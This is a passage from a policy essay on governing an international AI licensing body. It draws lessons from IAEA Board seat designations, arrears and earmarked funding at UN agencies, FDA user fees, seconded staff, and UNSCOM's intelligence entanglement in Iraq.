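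Most decisions need a simple majority, which the 13 designated members cannot reach alone. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, so together they could block it, because the 22 elected members make up only 63% of the Board. They could also stop the Board from meeting by staying away, because a quorum is two-thirds of all members, or 24. But the group includes the United States, China and Russia, and it seldom acts together. A designated seat is worth having mainly because its holder takes part in every decision, year after year.

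### The founders' bargain

In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) uses the Agency's archives to reconstruct seven decades of argument over the reserved seats. In 1955, the United States negotiated a first draft of the Statute with seven other governments, which provided for a board of 16 with ten reserved seats and six elected ones. Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

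Twelve states met in Washington in 1956 to revise the draft: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto". Outside the group, Burma feared a monopoly. Egypt, also not a member, sensibly argued that if seats were to depend on how advanced a country was, countries that claimed to be advanced should have to prove it, but the drafters did not adopt the idea.

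The 12 drafting states settled on a Board of 23, with 13 designated seats and ten elected ones. Ten of the designated seats were for the most advanced states, globally and by region. The other three were for producers of uranium and a supplier of technical assistance, and no state could hold one of those for two years running. A Preparatory Commission, made up of the 12 drafters and six other states, then chose the first designated members. Eleven of the 12 drafters received designated seats. The exception was Belgium, which the Statute named as one of four countries that could take turns in the producers' seats.

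India received the seat for South Asia. By 1969 its delegate was welcoming an interpretation of the Statute that required the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously" in the Agency's work. India may have changed its mind sincerely, but one would also expect that change from a state that had held such a seat for 12 years.

If Russia counts as the Soviet Union's successor, all ten states that held the advancement seats in 1957 hold designated seats today, despite nearly 70 years of technological change. Not all of them have served continuously. Argentina, for instance, held the Latin American seat in 1963.

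This is harder to call capture, because the drafters wrote their own advantage into the founding mandate. They also had a reasonable case, since an atomic agency without the countries that had reactors and uranium would have been of little use. Whoever drafts the charter of an AI body will be able to do the same, and the usual test for capture would not detect it.

### Growth by election and by designation

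| Year of change | Seats | Designated | Elected | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 35% |
| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 43 | 18 | 25 | 42% |

Pressure for the 1963 enlargement came from Africa and the Middle East, which formed a single region with one guaranteed elected seat. According to South Africa's delegate, the drafters had informally agreed that the region would get another, but in 1957 the General Conference elected a state from elsewhere. It passed over an African candidate again in 1961, at the same session that approved the extra seats. As a stopgap, Ghana and Tunisia attended the Board without a vote. This history gives smaller states negotiating an AI charter reason not to rely on a promise of seats until it is in the text.

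The 1973 change benefited elected members most, and they have outnumbered designated members ever since. In 1969, during the negotiations, the United States remarked that the existing arrangement already amounted to "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan suggested that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The amendment, which members passed by 54 votes to nine, raised the number of seats for the globally most advanced states from five to nine. It also abolished the seats for producers and suppliers, which were the only designated seats whose holders had to rotate.

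In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board. Africa had 23% of the members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the Board. The United States replied that technological advancement and financial support should count as well as geography, and Bangladesh's delegate observed that the Americans had found a new definition of equitable geographical distribution. Seven years of consultations produced nothing. But in 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a designated seat so that China could join. China took its seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until about five years later. Evidently the difficulty of amending the Statute was not what had prevented new elected seats.

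In 1999 the General Conference approved the latest enlargement of the Board, from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force. Developing countries had pressed hardest for a larger Board, yet the amendment would add five designated seats and only three elected ones, raising the designated share from 37% to 42%.

Some members cannot be elected because elected seats belong to regions, and each regional group decides whom to admit. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for about 30 years to join a group. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat anyway, and the Far East group admitted it after hurried negotiations on the conference floor. Twelve states still belong to no group. An AI body with regional seats could avoid this problem by assigning every member to a region when it joins.

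### How the holders keep their seats

The members who apply the criterion include those who benefit from it. Until 1973, designated members were a majority of the Board that made the designations. Today the 22 elected members could outvote them, and the Board did once replace a more advanced incumbent. In 1977, because of apartheid, it designated Egypt in place of South Africa, whose nuclear industry was well ahead. This has not become regular practice. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the designation followed from Article VI. The EU's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) had made much the same complaint. Elected members also have little reason to challenge a designated member, because they leave after two years and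 the state they tried to unseat might well still be there.

The criterion is so vague that an excluded state cannot show that the Board got it wrong. The Board specified only once, for the first General Conference, which members it had ranked among the most advanced in the world and which it had picked to represent their regions. In 1988, a working group tried six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that it was futile to look for a single decisive factor. After another round of consultations, described in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), members could not agree on any criterion and decided to go on designating states in alphabetical order.

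An expert group got further two years later. Its list, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has several dozen indicators under seven headings, from the number of power reactors to the use of radioisotopes in farming. The group marked each indicator as measurable, answerable with a yes or no or a grade, or hard to assess at all. Members broadly supported the list but could not agree how much each indicator should count. Two of them, a country's total nuclear generating capacity and its capacity per person, would produce quite different rankings. The Board's chair proposed using the list as non-binding guidance in a wider package, but the package collapsed.

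Changing the rules takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. By 2025 the 1999 amendment had 68 acceptances and needed 120. The IAEA's legal office points out that the required number keeps rising as new states join, but 68 would also have fallen well short of the 96 needed in 2007. The amendment also needs a 90% vote to confirm a list that places every member in a region. No such list exists, partly because of a long dispute over where Israel belongs.

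This obstacle differs from the American veto at the IMF. Thirteen states out of about 180 can't prevent the rest from accepting an amendment, but they don't need to, because most governments have not bothered to accept this one. Even most of the states that belong to no region have not accepted it. A requirement for mass ratification protects those who benefit from the existing rules, even if they do little to defend them.

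### The case for designated seats

Belgium gave the bluntest defence of the reserved seats in 1956, when it said that without the producers of uranium there would be no Agency. Likewise, there would be no AI licensing body without the states that host frontier developers. Offering them designated seats would concede less than offering them a veto, since the holder of a seat can still lose a vote.

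Continuity is a better reason than expertise for reserving Board seats for the most advanced states. Board members are governments, usually represented by diplomats, and the Agency can hire engineers from any country, so the reserved seats add less expertise than they might seem to. But about half of the elected members leave every year, and someone has to remember what a state promised the inspectors four years ago. The drawback is that a government that stays on the Board also has a great deal of influence over newer members.

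The argument that the most advanced states have the most at stake is the hardest to apply to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states without nuclear weapons have to accept the Agency's comprehensive safeguards. Five of the 13 designated members are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so they are mostly judging other countries when they vote on a safeguards case. An AI licensing board would spend most of its time on companies from the states that held its designated seats. Those states would have a larger stake than at the IAEA, but also a larger conflict of interest.

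### Who would count as "most advanced in AI"

Drafters would probably consider computing power, the number of frontier developers and testing capacity, meaning the ability of a government's own experts to assess a frontier model.

| Criterion | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Easiest way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, by location | United States, China, hosts of foreign data centres such as the United Arab Emirates | Countries with strong researchers but few large data centres | Counting announced sites as working ones |
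| Computing power, by owner | United States, China | Hosts of foreign data centres | Moving ownership to a subsidiary |
| Frontier developers | United States, China, possibly France | Most other countries, which have none | Paying for a national developer in name only |
| Testing capacity | United Kingdom, United States, Japan, Singapore | Hosts with data centres but few evaluators | Counting staff who have never had access to a frontier model |

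Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Those two would qualify under either version of the computing criterion, and countries with a percent or two each would compete for the remaining seats. One new data centre could move such a country several places up the ranking, so a board with ten designated seats would fill most of them based on differences too small to mean much. Two or three designated seats would be easier to justify.

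Counting each country's frontier developers runs into the same problem sooner. After the United States and China, only a handful of countries have even one company that is arguably near the frontier, and the rest would tie at zero. Somebody would also have to decide which country Google DeepMind counts toward, since its headquarters are in London and its owner is American. If the board defined "frontier developer", it could admit or exclude France by changing a threshold.

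Testing capacity would change the ranking most. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, its first members included Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. China has its own evaluators and would object to any measure based on membership of that network. Testing capacity is still the best criterion, because it rewards states for something the licensing body needs rather than for adding data centres or developers. Its main weakness is that evaluators learn by working on frontier models, so the countries that host the developers could hold back a competing state by denying its evaluators access to those models.

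### Making the seats easier to lose

Publishing the criteria would at least let an excluded state argue its case, which is what Egypt wanted in 1956. But the weights matter as much as the criteria. Suppose two countries are competing for the last seat, and one scores 80 out of 100 for computing power and 30 for testing, while the other scores 30 and 90. If computing power counts for 60% of the total and testing for 40%, the first country wins by 60 to 54. If computing power and testing count equally, it loses by 55 to 60. Once governments can work out which weights favor them, they will not agree on weights, as the IAEA's experts found, so an AI body should fix them in its charter, before anyone has measured the candidates.

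Having outsiders determine which states qualify would take the decision away from the incumbents. The International Labour Organization reserves ten places on its governing body for states "of chief industrial importance", and its constitution requires an impartial committee to consider who qualifies before the governing body decides. A state that disagrees can appeal to the full conference. Outside review has changed a result at least once, when India, initially left out, won a seat in 1922 after taking its claim to the Council of the League of Nations. For an AI body, a panel of statisticians could apply the published weights to audited figures. Spain made a similar proposal for the IAEA in 1982, to designate the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity according to data the Agency had verified. The panel's members would still need protection from the governments that appointed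 them.

The IAEA's one-year designations show that fixed terms do little if the holders can renew them forever. A limit on consecutive terms would work, but it would regularly remove the United States or China from a body that needs both. A compromise, based on the IAEA's old rotating seats for uranium producers, would let the top two or three states stay while those ranked below them take turns.

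Another option is to keep the reserved category but have all members vote on who fills it. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this every three years for the states "of chief importance in air transport". Russia lost its seat there in 2022 when it fell short of the votes it needed, but it has kept a seat at the IAEA despite the European Union's objections. Voting makes leading states answer to the other members, but they can also lose a seat for reasons unrelated to aviation. An AI body that voted out a leading state because of a war might find it much harder to inspect that state's data centres.

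Automatic review deals with the problem that 1999 exposed, because it doesn't wait for governments to act. Spain's formula would have recalculated the seats as membership and nuclear capacity changed. Spain projected 20 designated seats in 1983 and 23 by 1987, and the Soviet Union objected to such radical measures. Such a formula needs a cap on seats, or the Board will grow until it can't function. For AI, the simplest version is an expiry date. If the designated category lapsed after six years unless two-thirds of members voted to keep it, the incumbents would lose their designated seats if members did nothing. Leading states would dislike that risk, but they should be able to win the vote if they have a record of fair dealing.

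An AI board would need a recusal rule more than any other safeguard, and the IAEA offers no model for one. Its Statute does not require a member to recuse itself when the Board considers that member's own conduct. The UN Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but members have largely ignored the rule for decades. An AI body should therefore have its secretariat refuse to count a conflicted state's vote, rather than rely on the state to abstain. The body's charter would also have to define a firm's home state. A firm's headquarters, parent company and training run may be in three different countries, and a fourth may own shares through a state fund, as Abu Dhabi does in OpenAI.

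Recusal can also give a rival much more power over the decision, especially if votes are weighted. In the earlier example of five states voting by computing power, B had a Banzhaf index of 16.7% under a simple majority. If A has to stand aside because one of its own firms, a competitor of B's companies, has applied for a license, B's index rises to 50%. B then needs only one ally among the other three states, and they can outvote it only if they all agree.

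The distortion is much smaller when each member has one vote, which is a good reason to copy that part of the IAEA's design. Barring the home states of competing firms from voting as well would go too far, because neither the United States nor China could then vote on most frontier decisions, and neither would be likely to join on those terms. A better rule would tally each vote on refusing a licence twice, with and without the competitors' home states, and let the refusal stand only if it passed both times. B could then still speak and vote against A's firm, but its own vote could not block the licence. It could still press its allies to vote for refusal, and their votes would count both times.

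## Dependence on a few funders

A government that loses a vote on a licence can still decide whether to pay for the inspectors. At the IMF, members that contribute more money openly get more votes, through quotas. In organisations where every member has one vote, the influence of money is harder to see and depends on the kind of income the organisation receives.

Most such organisations rely on assessed contributions, the dues that members owe under an agreed scale. A member gains influence over them by paying late or threatening to leave. Earmarked contributions are voluntary, and the donor decides which work grows by naming the purpose. An AI licensing body could also charge its licensees fees, as medicines regulators do, but it would then depend on the companies it regulates. Gifts in kind, such as free computing time or early access to a model, cost the body nothing but can give the donor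 control over its work, since a licensee can end a test that runs on computers it donated.

### What arrears can buy

The UN sets each member's share of its regular budget roughly according to national income, up to a maximum of 22%. The United States has that maximum share, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The IAEA starts from the same scale but sets the largest payer's base rate at 25% and cuts most other rates by about 4% to compensate, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column co-written by a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general.

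The United States has twice used unpaid dues to change how the UN handles money. In 1985 Congress limited American payments to 20% of the UN budget, below the assessed 25%, until the UN weighted budget votes by contributions. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but in December 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the large payers something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered $926 million towards the American debt on conditions that included a lower American share of the budget. A year later the Assembly cut the maximum share for any member from 25% to 22%, and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gave $34 million to cover the first year's gap. Both times the United States made a specific demand that the other members could accept.

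Withholding money was much less effective at reversing a decision that members cared about. On 31 October 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American laws from 1990 and 1994 forbade funding any UN body that did so, and the Obama administration immediately stopped a payment of about $60 million. UNESCO lost the 22% of its dues that the United States owed. It had budgeted $653 million for 2012 and 2013 but planned to spend only $507 million in the next two years. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left at the end of 2018, and rejoined in 2023 owing about $600 million. Palestine remained a member throughout. The threat of losing American money may have worked better on other agencies, because Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, publicly discouraged Palestine from applying to them.

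The United States first left UNESCO in 1984 and is due to leave for a third time at the end of December 2026. This departure should do less damage because, by UNESCO's own figures, the United States now provides only about 8% of its total income.

The arrears of 2026 are much larger and have less to do with any particular decision. On 30 September the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Some of the peacekeeping debt builds up automatically, because Congress has capped American payments at 25% since 1994 while the UN charges 26.15%. China also pays late. In early July it owed about $430 million for the year, and only 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN had already abolished some 2,900 posts in January. In August, The Jerusalem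 Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that the United States planned to pay part of its debt. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, neither the United States nor Britain had paid any of its 2026 dues by the end of August, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026).

The IAEA's finances worsened within a year. Unpaid regular dues stood at €48.8 million at the end of 2024, or 11.5% of that year's assessment, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) gives a figure of €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of the assessment. In June the Director General told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International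 Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Neither government has publicly tied its dues to a demand about inspections, so the APLN column may go too far in calling the late payments "bullying behaviour". Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department itself credits the two agencies concerned with advancing American security. An AI licensing body could likewise lose its largest payer over a quarrel that has nothing to do with AI. Licensees would then benefit because fewer inspectors would visit them, though this would not be capture. Staff who know which government is late with its dues may also avoid annoying it, much as Clark and Dolan suspected at the World Bank.

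The usual penalty for arrears is the loss of a member's vote once it owes as much as its previous two years' dues. A state whose dues are €20 million a year can therefore fall €39 million behind, pay every later bill in full, and keep voting indefinitely. The IAEA (2025) publishes the minimum that each state without a vote must pay to regain it. The APLN column argues that the rule has so far prevented long defaults at the IAEA. It did not prevent one at UNESCO, where the United States accepted the loss of its vote.

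### Choosing the work

A donor can also steer an organisation without withholding money, by keeping dues flat and paying extra for the work it prefers. According to APLN, the main Western payers began insisting in the 1980s that UN budgets should not grow in real terms, and later that they should not grow even with inflation. Some governments then paid voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital. IAEA members similarly refused a 3.8% annual adjustment for inflation in the latest budget, which took €51 million out of the two-year proposal, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

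The Agency's plans for 2026 cost €759 million, of which the regular budget covers €442.1 million. Another €187.6 million of planned work will go ahead only if donors pay for it, and the rest is technical cooperation, which also relies heavily on voluntary money. The regular budget covers 77% of planned spending on verification, which includes inspections, so that work is fairly well protected. Nuclear security (guarding material against theft and sabotage) gets only €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs €43 million from donors.

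A programme that relies on donors for 85% of its money is likely to follow their interests, even if every project fits the mandate. Its funding is also less stable. Voluntary contributions to the Agency fell by 12% in 2024, largely because donations for its work in Ukraine dropped by €23.2 million.

A leading state could give an AI licensing body generous funding to investigate chip smuggling abroad and nothing towards testing its own companies' models. Each gift would be useful and within the mandate, so the other members would find it awkward to refuse. To show capture, they would have to compare all the work the state had funded with all the work it had left underfunded.

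The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on earmarked money far more than the IAEA does. Dues paid for only 16% of its programme budget in 2020–21, according to the WHO, and in 2022–23 donors earmarked 87% of their voluntary contributions. A budget funded this way can look healthy while parts of the organisation run short. In March 2025 the WHO had 96% of the money for its base budget, including projected funding. But members had been slower to pay their dues, so more of that money was tightly restricted, according to the WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, told the WHO's board that highly earmarked money leaves its managers "handcuffed". Arrears therefore increase the influence of earmarking, because dues are the money that managers can reallocate.

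In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the base budget by 2030–31. They have since approved two increases of 20%, and Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* puts dues at 40% of the base budget for 2026–27. Part of that progress comes from members cutting the budget from the $5.3 billion they originally approved to $4.2 billion. The same dues would have covered only about 32% of the original budget. Even before the second increase, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had warned that the 50% target could slip to 2032–33.

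The United States was the WHO's largest funder until it left on 22 January 2026. The WHO says it left without paying about $260 million in dues for the previous two years. The WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its posts by mid-2026, though other governments were also cutting their aid. Higher dues would have let the remaining members decide which work to save, but could not have prevented the losses, because a member that leaves stops paying both dues and gifts.

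### Fees from the regulated

Medicines regulators have long relied on industry funding. In *From FDA to MHRA: are drug regulators for hire?* (2022), Maryanne Demasi reported that companies supplied 96% of the Australian regulator's budget, 89% of the European Medicines Agency's, 86% of the British regulator's, and 65% of the budget for drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

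The American system began with a 1992 law that let the FDA charge fees and committed it to deciding most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. The current term ends in September 2027.

The US General Accounting Office found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The proportion of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.10% to 3.47%. A longer comparison by Cassie Frank and colleagues, *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (2014), was less reassuring. It covered 748 drugs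 approved between 1975 and 2009. Within 16 years of approval, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law had received the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Fees, extra staff and deadlines were introduced together, so neither comparison can separate their effects.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, separated the effect of review deadlines from that of fees. It compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Companies paid fees in both groups, so fees alone could not explain a difference. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a serious new warning. The withdrawal estimate is rough because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval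 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a fuller analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found a similar pattern around dates that no law had set. Regulators around the world approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and these drugs went on to have more serious side effects. Regulators seem to make worse decisions when they rush to finish pending work, regardless of who funds them.

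The evidence on fees alone is less worrying. Carpenter and colleagues concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs: Does the Source of Funding for FDA Staff Matter?* (2003) that reviews sped up because the FDA had more staff, regardless of who paid for them. The five-year renewals are more concerning because they give companies a regular chance to bargain over how the regulator works. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992. More than one in ten new approvals have relied on an indirect measure of benefit, such as a laboratory result. Patients' groups also wanted quicker approvals, so these figures do not show that industry money caused these changes.

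An AI body could charge fees without promising to finish reviews by a set date, though developers racing each other would ask for one. If it accepts deadlines and misses one, it should extend the review and never license the model by default. Fees would also come from far fewer payers than in medicine. If ten licensees paid equal amounts, each would provide a tenth of the fee income, so losing one to a merger or a move to a country outside the system would leave a noticeable gap.

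### One budget with a quarter missing

Suppose an AI licensing body spends €120 million a year. Members owe €80 million of that in dues, and donors give the other €40 million for purposes they name. One leading state pays a quarter of each, with €20 million in dues and €10 million earmarked for model evaluation.

| Function | From dues (€ million) | Earmarked (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
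| Licensing decisions and appeals | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Model evaluation | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Data-centre inspection | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Security and computer systems | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Management and premises | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Help for national regulators | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

On 1 January the state stops paying. The body immediately loses the €10 million for evaluation and is €20 million short in dues. It cannot use the other donors' €30 million to fill the gap. It cannot safely cut security either, since a leak of one developer's secrets could end cooperation with all of them, and it still needs managers and people to issue decisions. The missing dues therefore have to come out of evaluation and inspection, whose combined budget falls from €64 million to €34 million. By withholding 25% of the body's income, the state has cut the examination of developers by 47%, while help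 for national regulators continues in full.

The managers then have to choose between cutting evaluation and cutting inspections. If they keep every inspection, the evaluation budget falls from €40 million to €10 million, and the body has to rely mostly on the developers' own test results. If they protect what remains of the evaluation budget, they can only visit the data centres that the €4 million of earmarked money covers.

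A reserve would delay this choice. Suppose the body holds €10 million in reserve and all the other members pay their €60 million on 1 January. If the work that depends on dues continues at its normal cost of about €6.7 million a month, the money runs out in mid-November. In the second year, with the reserve gone, it runs out at the end of September. If the other members also pay late, the reserve alone lasts six weeks.

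The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a similar problem in November 2026, when it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the organisation may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Such organisations find it hard to cut spending quickly because most of their money goes on staff. At the IAEA, salaries and benefits take up 74% of the operational regular budget.

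### What each safeguard costs

A lower ceiling on any payer's share would reduce the damage from a default. At 15%, the leading state in the example would owe €12 million in dues, which is €8 million less, and the gap it could cause would shrink by the same amount. The other members would have to pay 13% more, and some would object to subsidising the richest country in the system. The ceiling also has to cover earmarked money, or the state could donate the €8 million it saved and attach conditions.

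A levy on large purchases of computing power could replace most dues. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills similarly collect contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. If buyers spent €400 billion a year on advanced AI chips, a levy of 0.02% would raise €80 million. Few buyers would notice the cost, but the income would rise and fall with chip sales. A 30% fall in sales would remove €24 million, more than the €20 million in dues that the defaulting state withheld. The few governments that host chip companies could also obstruct collection. The body would also have a conflict of interest, because its income would grow with the industry it restrains. Contractor fees create the same conflict at the International Seabed Authority.

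Developers should pay fees into a common fund when they apply, whatever the decision. The FDA's system is partly similar. Most of its prescription-drug fees are annual charges on approved products, but the law fixes the total, so one more approval doesn't increase its income. For an AI body, 20 applications at €1 million each would raise €20 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. The fee would be a much heavier burden on a small developer, especially after a refusal, but a discount for small developers would mean higher fees for the rest. A common fund would remove the financial reward for approving a particular model, but the body would still depend on the industry as a whole.

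Multi-year budgets make it harder for funders to use the threat of withholding an annual payment. The Global Environment Facility collects pledges for four years at a time. But many legislatures approve spending annually, so a pledge from the US government depends on the next spending bill. The body would also have to estimate its costs years ahead, when the cost of a proper evaluation might double. Leaving a tenth of the dues unallocated would help, but it would leave €8 million a year less for planned work.

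A reserve is probably the best value if it is big enough. The body in the example would need €40 million to last the two years before the defaulting state lost its vote. Members could build this up over five years by paying 10% more in dues. The IAEA's working capital fund holds about €15 million, less than two weeks of its regular budget, and the Agency has been preparing a proposal to enlarge it. The UN had larger cash reserves, held in two funds, but had spent both by the start of 2026.

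An agency with large earmarked balances still needs a reserve. At the end of 2024 the IAEA held €931 million in cash and investments, and its auditor asked whether holding so much was efficient. But much of the money was in funds with restricted uses, and 18 months later the Agency warned that it would soon be unable to cover its operations.

Rules on unspent money can make a shortfall worse. Until the General Assembly suspended the practice in June, the UN had to credit members with any part of the budget it had not spent, even if it had never received the money. If the body in the example did this, it would collect and spend €60 million in the first year, then subtract the missing €20 million from the next year's bills, which would total €60 million. The leading state would owe a quarter of that, and if it withheld its share again, only €45 million would arrive. An AI body should return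 only money it has received, and only once its reserve is full.

Banning company gifts would cost the body little, except for computing time. If evaluators needed €6 million of it a year, buying it would take nearly a quarter of the dues available for evaluation. They might well have to buy it from a licensee, since several frontier developers belong to the large cloud companies. But a contract would at least give the body rights that a gift does not. Model access should not count as a gift, because the licence should require it. The ban would also have to cover gifts in kind from any state that hosts a licensee. Otherwise, a company could donate computing time to its home government, which would then pass it on to the body.

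## Staff on loan from governments and companies

Free staff are also a gift in kind, and an AI licensing body would find them harder to refuse than free computing time. The body could buy computing time at the market price, but it could not match market salaries for people who know how to test a frontier model. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and an international body would probably pay salaries closer to the institute's than to Meta's.

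The usual solution is secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee to an organisation but remains the employer. Some skills are hard to get any other way. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, and only a state can clear a person to handle its secrets. The state can also revoke the clearance, which would in practice end the loan early.

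### What the lender keeps

An evaluator on loan from an American agency is still paid by that agency, depends on it for promotion, and goes back to it after a year or two. The evaluator therefore has a much more direct reason to avoid a finding that is awkward for the agency than the World Bank staff in Clark and Dolan's study, who worked for the Bank itself. An evaluator on loan from a company may also own shares whose value depends on the licence.

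A government that lends staff to an international body can keep a lot of control over their jobs there. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from Soviet service. His UN supervisors had praised his work and recommended him for a permanent post, but the UN let his contract expire that December because it was based on a loan from his government. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the tribunal's ruling.

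Yakimetz was on the UN's payroll, which shows that a salary from the organisation does not by itself make someone independent. The Soviet Union made its nationals hand over part of their UN pay. In 1985 a US Senate committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, though this estimate came from the Soviet Union's Cold War opponent.

Staff on loan also take home what they have learned. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists developing a state's own skills among the benefits of lending experts to the Agency. That is harmless when the skill is measuring uranium, but an AI evaluator could take home the body's unpublished tests and a competitor's secrets. A developer that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them without making it any safer.

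### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The United Nations lists commissioners from countries as different as China, Nigeria, Venezuela and the United States, but they met only about twice a year. Governments lent and paid most of the staff who did the daily work.

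This arrangement had advantages. Few people outside national weapons programmes knew what a hidden germ-warfare laboratory would look like, and UNSCOM had no time to train its own experts. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 they helped force Iraq to admit it had run a biological weapons programme.

Looking for things that a government is hiding is close to what spies do. UNSCOM used photographs from American U-2 planes, and its staff intercepted Iraqi communications to learn where weapons might be. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had used equipment hidden in UNSCOM's camera-monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge. American officials accepted that intelligence staff had worked with the inspectors, but said they had done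 so to help disarm Iraq.

Former UNSCOM staff disagree about who knew and how far the influence went. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, said that UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, arranged a meeting with the CIA. In Ritter's account, the CIA agreed to let Israel interpret UNSCOM's aerial photographs as long as nobody could trace this to the Americans. Richard Butler, the Australian who chaired UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, denied that it had spied for anyone. His Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to steer inspections for their own purposes. Much of the detail comes from anonymous officials or from Ritter, who resigned in 1998 and accused Washington of undermining the inspections.

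The best-documented abuse fell short of capture. If Gellman's report is right, the United States used UNSCOM as cover, but the hidden equipment did not change UNSCOM's decisions. Ekéus's accusation is closer to capture, because it concerns where inspectors went and why, but it is harder to prove. An AI body could suffer both kinds of abuse. A rule against improper influence on its decisions would cover only the second, because an evaluator could copy a competitor's training methods and still write an honest report.

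UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, and never returned. Iraq had obstructed them for years, so the spying was not the only cause, but it gave Iraq a respectable reason to refuse them. Iraq did not let in another team of UN weapons inspectors until almost four years later.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the Washington Institute, France, Russia and China abstained even though the United States had softened the text to meet French and Russian concerns.

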